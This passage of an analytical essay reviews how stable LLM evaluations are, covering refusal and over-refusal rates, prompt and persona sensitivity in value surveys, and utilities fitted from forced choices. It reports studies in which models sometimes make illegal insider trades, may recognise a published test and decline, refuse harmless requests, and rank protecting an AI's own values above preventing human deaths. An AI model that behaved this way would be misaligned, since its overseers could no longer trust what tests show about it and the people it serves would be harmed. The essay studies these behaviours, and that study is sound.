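| Where the model complies | Highest rate on any request | Requests on which five runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time on every request | 2% | About 10 |
| 20% of the time on ten requests | 20% | About 7 |
| Every time on two requests | 100% | 0 |

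A single run per request would show about two failures in each case. The model in the bottom row has the most stable refusals but also the two worst failures, because it consistently complies with those two requests. A low flip rate is therefore evidence of consistency but not of safety.

Larsen found this kind of concentration after sorting the requests by topic. The compliance rate on the 112 requests about copyrighted material was 45.9%, and for 89.3% of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. A model that complied at the 45.9% rate on copyright requests and refused everything else would have an average compliance rate of 5.9% over all 876 requests. Larsen's explanation is that instability concentrates where it is unclear whether a request is harmful, much as the Reddit verdicts flipped more often in close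 cases.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless requests that six current models had refused once and sent each request four more times. The share of requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

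These figures depend heavily on how the two judge models' labels are combined. They cover only replies on which both judges agreed, and the judges disagreed most about borderline replies. When all replies were included, and only those that both judges called refusals were counted as refusals, the share rose in every model, to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Both calculations also exclude requests that a model refused at first and then answered all four times, although those first refusals were clearly not a fixed policy.

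Providers often run a separate filter that can stop a request before the model answers, so some refusals don't come from the model. On Jordan's full set of 7,664 harmless, controversial and harmful requests, the filter stopped 794 of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused 790. On one set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. A tester who adds these together is measuring the disposition of the whole service, which may differ from the model's.

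### Stated roles, purposes and identities

A professional reason for asking should make a model more willing to help with a harmless request, or leave it unmoved. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found the opposite. They gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests on topics such as violence and crime, with and without a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. These are the average refusal rates over five topics:

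| Model | French, no role | French, role stated | German, no role | German, role stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 46% | 16% | 52% |
| Apertus 8B | 2% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6% | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | Under 1% | 0% | Under 1% |

In English, refusals by the first three models also rose when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. Rewording the role statements made little difference, so no single phrase explains this directional shift. Qwen 3 refuses so rarely that saturation could hide a similar shift.

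The size of the shift is much less predictable. On paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, stating the role raised Llama's refusals from 18.8% to 69.0% in English but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. In the table, German was the language in which stating the role affected Llama most.

Statements of authorization show a similar pattern. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned it more often when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers also removed the mention from refused requests, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But rerunning only the refused requests would lower the rate even without an edit, so this drop is weaker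 evidence than it appears. The researchers suggest that models associate claims of authorization with attempts at deception.

Personal details can have a similar effect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) placed a short biography before tasks that a model carried out with software tools, then added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The Claude 4.5 models refused more of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on those tasks fell from 59.5% with no biography to 50.7% with one and 44.6% with the disclosure added, while GPT-5 mini's stayed near 75%. The effects were modest, and some were not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. Yildirim used only one biography, so the effect may depend on its wording.

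Changing who benefits from a request produced no overall shift in refusals. Jordan compared pairs of requests that differed only in whether the purpose was to help others or to serve the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the requests meant to help others and 76.5% of those meant to serve the user. Of the 88 pairs, 56 had identical refusal rates, 15 had a higher rate when the purpose was to help others, and 17 had a lower one. With four runs per version, random variation between runs could explain much of the difference within pairs.

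### Wording and answer format

Small changes of wording can matter as much as a stated role. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that one alarming word in a harmless request could account for 3 to 28 points of the refusal rate, depending on the model, while an inert word accounted for at most 2. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), refusal rates for requests to recommend doctors or nursing homes ranged from 0% to 64–84%, depending on the paraphrase. The paraphrases refused most often asked for advice or about trust. A model could reasonably treat those as requests to vouch for someone, so part of the range may reflect a change in the question.

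The answer format can also shift refusals in one direction. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that several older open-weight models refused harmless text-labelling tasks more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. The effect was clearest when models judged whether a text was offensive, weaker when they judged politeness, and almost absent when they judged logical relations between sentences. A refusal rate from a free-response test may therefore not hold for a test that demands a label.

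Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Safety scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points for social bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. The sycophancy gap went in the same direction for every model, but ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these questions measured refusal. The scoring method also changed with the format, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. The consistent shift in scores therefore need not reflect a shift in the models' dispositions.

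In a different comparison, Gringras found that adding a critic and a round of revision changed over-refusal only from 30.9% to 32.0%, a difference that chance could explain. The scoring method mattered more. A keyword search for refusals agreed poorly with a judge model, and using it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In Jordan's tests, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% according to a search for standard refusal phrases and 20.9% according to the judges. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. A prompt that changes only how a model phrases its refusals could therefore appear to change how often it refuses.

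### Thirty versions of an insider-trading test

Scheurer and colleagues (2024) published a scenario in which a model acts as a stock trader, receives inside information and must decide whether to trade on it illegally. Declining to trade is a kind of refusal, although no user has made a harmful request. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) reworded this scenario using nine classes of change, without altering the decision or the stakes, and ran each version 300 times at temperature 0.7.

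Four of the seven models sometimes made the illegal trade. For these models, the researchers measured how strongly each class affected the decision, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association):

| What changed | Strength of effect |
|---|---|
| The AI's name; the manager's name; the stock; the names of the software tools (four classes) | 0.11–0.16 |
| The company's name; the formatting (two classes) | 0.20–0.25 |
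| Wording and sentence structure; wording plus tool names; everything at once (three classes) | Above 0.53 |

DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trading differed by 70.7 percentage points between the prompt versions with the lowest and highest rates. The gap was 88.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. The number of trials implies about 30 versions per model. With 300 runs of each version, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 points if the true rate were always 50%, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

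The gaps are clear evidence that the rates vary with the prompt's wording, but they don't show that rewording shifts them in one direction. The gap between the highest and lowest rates could be the same size whether the rewordings mostly raised the original rate, mostly lowered it or did both. For these four models, the decision varied randomly between runs, with probabilities that depended on the wording.

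DeepSeek's behavior on the original wording also depended on temperature, with illegal trades in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at temperature 0.6. If tested only at temperature 0, the model would have seemed to have a nearly fixed policy of declining. Lowering the temperature reliably exaggerates a model's leaning only when the answer is a single choice. A long reply contains many choices, and the most probable first steps need not lead to the most common decision.

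### A robust disposition or a familiar test

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 9,000 runs each of the reworded scenarios (27,000 in total). This result rules out frequent failures but not rare ones. A model that traded illegally in 1% of runs of one version would still have about a 5% chance of making no illegal trades in 300 runs. Rewording could also change how often a model trades illegally without the test detecting it, if the rates stay this low.

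Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or that training may have taught them to recognise this published scenario and decline. The rewordings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every version kept the structure of the original. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly suggests that public test prompts may have been in the training data of safety filters, which performed worse on new prompts than on public ones.

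New scenarios could separate the explanations if they changed the story and the offence independently:

| Scenario | Robust disposition | Recognition of the published test |
|---|---|---|
| Published story, reworded | Declines | Declines |
| Unpublished story with the same offence, such as an agent buying land on a leaked planning decision | Declines | May go ahead |
| Published story, but the information is already public | May trade | Declines |

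The last row needs support from the second. A model that declined to trade on public information might have recognised the test, or it might be overcautious about tips, which would be another case of over-refusal. If it also committed the offence in the unpublished story, recognition would be the better explanation. The new stories would also need to resemble ordinary work, since a model might behave well in any scenario that looked like a test, even one it had never seen.

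Libert and colleagues wrote three new scenarios, and paraphrasing them moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions by up to 99 points and GPT-5.4's by up to 97. But these models are later versions of the ones that never made the illegal trade, and the researchers designed the new scenarios so that both options were defensible. In one, an agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's approval. A model could be firmly disposed against insider trading and have no firm disposition about the leak, so the large swings don't show that the earlier models refused because they recognised the test.

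## How much of a value score comes from the model and how much from the prompt

Researchers often measure a model's values with questionnaires written for people. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in many countries to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. To ask a model this, a researcher copies the question and scale into a prompt, tells the model to reply with only a number, and may add a role such as "You are an average human being". The researcher can then compare the number with national averages or with other models' answers.

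A difference between two models' answers means little unless it is larger than what rewording the prompt would cause. Suppose one model answers 7 and another answers 5. If rewording moves each answer by about half a point, the models probably differ. If it moves them by three points, and not together, another wording could reverse their order. A rewording that raised both answers equally would preserve the gap but could change which countries the models resemble.

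### Three assumptions behind cultural comparisons

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first, stability, is that results don't depend on how the researcher presents the survey. They took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, reversed the order of the options, and asked for either the option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

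This result looks more like a directional shift than randomness, despite the paper's title. The effect size compares average ratings under two formats. Random changes would mostly cancel out over 180 questions, but a tendency to choose the first option would not, because reversing the list changes which answer it favors.

Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters under several formats:

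| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the letters together or separately | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 | 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The instability varied across values. Asking for reasons most affected preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but barely changed ratings related to accepting hierarchy.

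The second assumption is that a model that resembles a culture on a few issues tends to resemble it on others. The models answered a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, and Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of people's survey answers, so this is a reason to distrust short questionnaires, not evidence that models are less coherent than people.

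The third assumption is that prompts can steer a model toward a culture's views. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the average distance between models' and countries' answers was 6.14 times the distance between countries. An automatically optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because a model picks one option per question, while a country's figures average over many people, and a single citizen's answers would also lie far from that average.

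### Noise compared with the spread between models

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* compares three sources of variation directly. The researchers gave twelve models the ten survey questions behind a well-known map of national cultures. They ran one prompt with ten random seeds, then tried 30 prompt variants, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (standard, friendly and combative). For each model and question, they calculated

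noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*seed + *σ*prompt) / *σ*culture

where the first two terms are standard deviations over seeds and prompt variants, and *σ*culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question (42%), and its median was 0.87. Three combinations had no ratio because a model refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 variants.

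For example, Yi-6B's answers about the importance of God had a standard deviation of 1.48 over seeds and 0.99 over prompt variants, while the spread between models was 1.90. The ratio of variation within the model to variation between models is (1.48 + 0.99) / 1.90, or 1.30.

Adding the two standard deviations is deliberately cautious. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add instead, giving a combined standard deviation of √(1.48² + 0.99²) = 1.78 and a ratio of 0.94, just under the threshold of 1. On the published figures, about three-quarters of the 49 combinations would still exceed 1 this way, so the overall finding holds under either method.

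The ratio describes a single run of a single wording, and averaging can reduce it greatly. With 30 wordings run once each and independent errors, the noise in Yi-6B's average would fall to 1.78 / √30, or 0.33, and the ratio to 0.17. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that repeating one design doesn't remove the effects of its fixed choices, such as the temperature or scoring method.

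A model can have a low ratio and still give unstable answers. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its reference answer on 25 of 29 other prompt variants, yet its ratio was only 0.57. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points across the variants, which is small only compared with the 2.16-point spread between models. The ratio is also a lower bound, because the researchers ran Claude at deterministic settings, which made its seed term zero.

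Some of the variation treated as noise in the ratio is a directional shift. The friendly and combative tones both moved the models, on average, toward the self-expressive and secular corner of the cultural map. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Some variants may also change the question, since "a world citizen" could reasonably express less national pride than "a typical person".

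The broadest result held despite these problems. All ten models that the researchers could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half under the standard tone. The data support this general lean much better than any claim that a particular model resembles a particular country.

### Three ways to read an answer

How an answer is extracted also affects the score. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The first uses the probability of the option's label, such as "A". The second uses the perplexity of the full answer, a measure of how improbable its tokens are on average. The third samples ten written replies and counts the options chosen.

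| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt style (a plain question, a reply already begun for the model, or a worked example) | The full-answer method changed least on average; neither of the others was consistently better |
| Order or labels of the options | The full-answer method was again the most stable; written replies were more stable than label probabilities in the Llama and Qwen models |
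| A persona from one of six countries | Answers usually moved toward that country's survey results, most often by the largest amount with label probabilities; written replies moved little in several models |

Larger models were generally more stable, but averaging over prompt styles did not remove the effects of option order and labels.

Part of the full-answer method's stability comes from its formula. Suppose two four-token answers have average token probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. The first answer as a whole is 16 times as probable as the second, a split of about 94% to 6%. The method instead divides the scores in proportion to the averages, giving 67% to 33%. Flattening the probabilities makes them change less under any perturbation. This flattening doesn't explain why the leading answer also changed less often in some models.

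Stability isn't enough to make a method useful. Shen and colleagues note that a method giving every option equal probability would be perfectly stable but provide no information. They therefore checked whether the measured values predicted how models rated actions in everyday situations, such as moving elderly parents into the family home. Most correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3.

### Why published shares conflict

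Estimates of how much of the variance in scores comes from personas range from under 4% to about 90%. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had models judge how kind one another's replies were and attributed 79% of the variance in scores to personas. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gave models personas with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and attributed about 90% of the variance to the personas. *Measure what Matters* (2025) reports only 3.75% on tests of judgment in workplace-style situations. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice between equivalent wordings and formats often affected personality test scores more than personas did.

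| Study | Personas | Other features varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic, corporate | Five models | 79% persona, 21% model |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Low, moderate and high ADHD | Seven models, three prompt formats | 92.3% persona, 0.3% model, 0.5% format |
| *Measure what Matters* | Assigned identities | The situation | 3.75% persona, about 39% situation |
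| Schwager and colleagues | Five ordinary people | Five versions each of the persona text, instructions, questions and option labels | Equivalent versions explained more than personas on many questions |

The figures for Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues come from the models' answers to a self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The low, moderate and high personas averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, so the design produced a wide range on the trait the questionnaire measures. Almost any other influence would account for a small share of that variance.

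Within the moderate persona alone, however, prompt format accounts for about 40% of the variance in scores. The average score was 15.1 when the prompt described the persona with numerical ratings, 21.1 with ordinary text and 19.3 with a paraphrase of that text. The variance between these averages is about 6.3, compared with 15.9 for all the moderate scores (the square of their standard deviation, 3.99). The total variance across all three personas is about 140, so the same 6.3 would be less than 5% of it.

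The published share for format is even smaller, at 0.5%, partly because the statistical model estimated a single format effect for all three personas. The numerical format lowered the moderate persona's average by about five points, barely changed the low persona's, and raised the high persona's by less than two, so its average effect across the three was much smaller.

Schwager and colleagues used a much narrower range of personas. They took their five personas from an existing collection, and acknowledge that the descriptions may say too little about the relevant personality traits. Their 13 models were small, at most 14 billion parameters each. Changing the instructions or the option labels usually moved answers more than rewording the persona or question did. On the main questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by roughly half a point to one point on a five-point scale.

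EigenBench's 79% has another complication. Chang and colleagues count all variation within a model as the persona's share, including cases where a persona affects two models differently. Invented kindness scores show the problem:

| | Empathetic persona | Corporate persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The calculation would attribute all of this variance to the persona, even though neither persona raises scores overall and the pattern depends just as much on the model.

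The remaining 21% is also weak evidence by itself for Chang and colleagues' interpretation that models have dispositions that persist across personas. With five models and five personas, randomly shuffling the 25 scores would still attribute about 17% to the model on average. Chance would account for much less if the personas affected all models similarly, so the interpretation depends on whether they did, which the two percentages don't show.

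In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a 40-statement values questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on real requests for advice, each with four actions that reflect different values. They report prompt sensitivity across five versions of the instructions, which is a different measure from the earlier percentages. It was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the advice questions. In two further tasks, which asked four of the models to identify or adopt an assigned value, it was 1.8% and 1.7%.

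These figures are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), not shares of variance, and they depend on where a scale starts. If answers on a scale from 1 to 6 average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the coefficient is 10%. Renumbering the scale from 0 to 5 raises it to 13% without changing any answer.

The questionnaire also has only about four statements for each of its ten values, while each value appears in about 6,000 of the advice questions, so random changes cancel out much more in the advice scores. The lower figure for advice is therefore good evidence that the overall value profile is stable, but not that individual choices are stable. The models' profiles were also nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, so a stable profile does little to distinguish one model from another.

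### Shifts that the prompt asks for

If an empathetic persona makes a model's answers kinder, the change is a directional shift, but the model is following instructions, as in the earlier example of the defence lawyer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) separates three kinds of prompt that are easy to confuse. The examples here use Egypt:

| Prompt | What a move toward Egyptian survey answers would suggest |
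|---|---|
| The user is from Egypt | The model adapts its answer to the user without being told to |
| Answer as a person from Egypt | The model follows the instruction |
| Predict how a person from Egypt would answer | The model has some information about opinion in Egypt |

Only the first shift resembles sycophancy. In the other two, the model is following the prompt's instructions, although it could still do so badly or rely on stereotypes.

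Some studies choose personas to produce large effects. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used them to make responses as varied as possible, in order to study how the language of an answer relates to its score. If personas account for a large share of the variation in such data, that partly reflects how they were chosen.

When an instruction shifts a model's answers, the shift still needs to be tested across different wordings of the instruction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares interpersonal advice from models given a persona with advice generated in the persona's native language. Under three wordings of the persona, 14 of 17 linguistic differences kept the same direction, and the three that reversed were not statistically significant. The size of the differences depended on the wording, so this is good evidence for the direction of the persona's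 effect but weaker evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

### What remains of the model's own tendency

Comparing models under the same persona is one way to look for a model's own tendency. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed only 0.3% of the variance in self-reports to the model, but the moderate persona averaged 15.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.1 in GPT OSS 120B. The model's share of the variance was small despite this gap of more than six points because the personas ranged so widely.

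Another way is to leave the persona out. Without one, the models in that study scored 14.7 on the ADHD questionnaire, not far below the moderate persona's 18.5. But when other models rated the accounts of a working day that these models wrote, the average was only 2.2, compared with 15.6 for the moderate persona. Someone who saw only the questionnaire scores would have inferred a trait that hardly appeared in the models' writing.

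The values models report on questionnaires also differ from those they show in their behaviour. Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7. Grok 4 gave itself 7 but ranked sixth when the models judged one another's replies, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and ranked third. In Huang and colleagues' study, models' answers to the questionnaire and to the advice questions correlated at only 0.32. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the link between stated values and choices is weak in people too.

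Even a reliable difference between models may not be a difference in the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and well-being. One shared pattern explained 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores. Models that scored high on this pattern tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones.

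The models disagreed less on many of the items about experience when they were told to answer as a typical human. That fits the idea that they differ partly in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves. However, the item properties that Plisiecki and colleagues measured explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items followed the pattern. Two models could therefore differ consistently on an empathy questionnaire because one more readily describes itself as having feelings, even if both would give a distressed user the same advice.

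## Whether forced choices reveal a settled ranking

Questionnaire scores depend heavily on how the prompt presents the rating scale. Researchers can avoid scales by asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers and repeating the question for many pairs. If the model has a settled ranking, its choices should be consistent with one another. For example, if it prefers a kayak to $10, and lower world poverty to a kayak, it should also prefer lower world poverty to $10.

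### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they showed every pair in both orders.

They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. Their Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats the utility of outcome *i* as varying randomly around a mean μᵢ with variance σᵢ². The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

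P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose $10 has a mean utility of 0, a kayak 0.5 and lower poverty 2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1 for every pair:

| Choice | Difference in means | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak over $10 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Lower poverty over kayak | 1.5 | 93% |
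| Lower poverty over $10 | 2.0 | 98% |

Fitting the model involves finding the means and variances that best explain the observed shares. The separate variances make the model flexible enough that, if lower poverty beat $10 only 80% of the time, it could still match all three shares by giving the $10 about 17 times the variance of lower poverty and the kayak almost none. With three outcomes, the model has four free numbers to match three percentages, so the fit is no real test. With 500 outcomes, it has 998 free numbers for up to 124,750 pairs, so a good fit is informative.

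No choice of means and variances can produce a cycle in which the kayak usually beats $10, lower poverty usually beats the kayak, and $10 usually beats lower poverty. If a model's choices contain such a cycle, the fit represents the contradiction as random noise around a single ranking. If the data combined several situations, the fit would also represent any preference that changes with the situation as noise.

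### The case for coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

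The researchers tested robustness by translating the questions, adding typos, rewording them, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long programming logs. Utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models they report. The correlation can be low when a prompt changes the utilities a lot. It was only 0.13 between a model told to be Bernie Sanders and the same model told to be Donald Trump.

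These results are good evidence of a broad ranking that survives changes in the prompt's form, but much weaker evidence about close comparisons. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so most triples contain large differences in value, which make cyclic preferences unlikely. A correlation across that range would also stay high if many neighbouring outcomes swapped ranks.

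The most striking claims depend on finer differences. To compare quantities, the researchers fitted

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is a number of lives, for example. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another, and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a ratio can come from a modest preference. If two countries have the same *a* but different *b*, the exchange rate is exp(difference in *b* / *a*). With an invented *a* of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. At the variances in the example above, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. Small changes in utility can therefore change an exchange rate a great deal.

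### When the choice is part of a writing task

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such rankings depend on context, using the four writing tasks described earlier and a version with no task. They collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, four of them matters of taste. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested paraphrases and six temperatures. Each test below asks whether two conditions produced different choices on one trait, at the 5% significance level:

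| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the tests significant, so the temperature result is consistent with no effect. The paraphrase result could also be due to chance. If the 30 tests were independent, three or more would be significant by chance about 19% of the time. The writing task produced significant results far too often for chance to explain. These controls cover only one model and the country rankings, so they don't show how much a paraphrase would change utilities.

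The changes also followed the same pattern in every model. Compared with its average over the five contexts, each model ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a vlog and countries in the Global North higher when it had no task. The gap between the two groups' average ranks moved by 1.9 positions across contexts on matters of taste and by 0.4 on factual traits.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the effect of context is concentrated in subjective choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception by their own test, since 14 of its 20 comparisons on factual traits were significant, compared with 19 of 40 on matters of taste. A significant difference may still be small, and small differences are easier to detect when a model's answers are otherwise consistent. But six of those 14 comparisons concerned life expectancy, and a change of task is no reason to change an answer about life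 expectancy. Some of the effect of context is therefore probably error rather than a change of preference.

The second experiment estimated utilities for 50 outcomes involving money, human lives, animals, world events, AI capabilities and the model's own future. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The correlation stayed high because the average outcome moved only 2.5 places out of 50. Five contexts make ten pairs, and an outcome counts toward the 60.8% if its rank changed significantly in any of them. When each outcome was compared across each pair separately, 21.9% of the comparisons showed a significant change.

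### How much exchange rates changed

Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This result is weaker than it appears, partly because the largest of several estimates is usually too high and the smallest too low. The factor also grows with the number of contexts. The ratios in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. If the logarithms of the ratios were random draws from one normal distribution, that spread would produce a largest-to-smallest factor of about 2.47 across five contexts and about 3.3 across ten.

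Ratios are also unstable when the lower number is close to zero. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 and each estimate for outcome B could be wrong by 0.1:

| Utility of B | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 20 | 3-fold |

This problem probably explains much of the extreme variation, such as the 5% of pairs in Mistral Small 4 whose ratios varied more than 155-fold.

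A Thurstonian model determines only differences between utilities, so the researchers chose a zero point by setting the outcome "no change" to zero in every context. If A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 0.5, their ratio is 4. A context that made "no change" half a point less attractive would raise them to 2.5 and 1, and the ratio would fall to 2.5 even though the difference between A and B was still 1.5.

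Comparisons with $1 million or $100 million should be less distorted by division by a small number, if the models value large sums well above "no change". For human lives, those ratios still differed between two contexts by a factor of about 1.4. The exchange rates therefore seem to depend on context, though less than the headline figure suggests. These factors also compare ratios of utilities, so a factor of 1.4 doesn't mean the model would trade 1.4 times as many lives. Mazeika and colleagues' method, which converts utilities into numbers of lives, could give a larger or smaller change.

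### The model's preference or the audience's

A model that chooses a "cooler" country for a vlog may be predicting what viewers would like. Trhlik and colleagues don't rule this out, but argue that context matters whatever the cause. That is right for anyone who needs to predict the model's choices, but the cause matters more to someone who wants to know what the model values. A model that consistently aims to please its audience could choose differently in every context.

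The same ambiguity affects a test in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on the model's capabilities and behaviour. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Claude's choices between pairs of options in a narrow scenario about welfare shifted substantially with who asked and how. Who asks can be a social cue, so the result could reflect deference as well as a context-conditioned preference. It still adds evidence that a recent commercial model's pairwise choices vary with the situation.

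Audience prediction explains the changes in choices about taste better than those about life expectancy. It could also explain some choices between grave outcomes. For each of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for preventing one human death there can be compared with its preference for preventing changes to an AI's own values. It ranked protecting the AI's values higher for six regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A school essay may prompt an argument about AI autonomy, but we can't tell from the utilities alone whether the model adopted that argument or wrote what it expected a teacher to reward.

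### Ladders of better outcomes

Even within one context, a fitted utility might not predict choices about new outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by improving one side of a choice step by step. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step "ladders". A ladder could run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They then used GPT-5.5 to check that the steps were in the right order.

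The models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed outcomes. If a model prefers a decent generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. A curve showing the share of trials in which it chooses the generator should therefore never fall as the generator improves. Over 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these curves never fell. The average rises to 62.8% without GLM-4.5 Base, which had no chatbot training and scored 10.1%.

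The models did much better when comparing two versions of the same outcome directly, choosing the better one 97.3% of the time. Ladder position also helped predict held-out choices. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome receives a higher predicted score than a trial in which it did not. AUC averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the ladder positions. The models' choices thus responded strongly to improvements but did not always follow the ladder's order.

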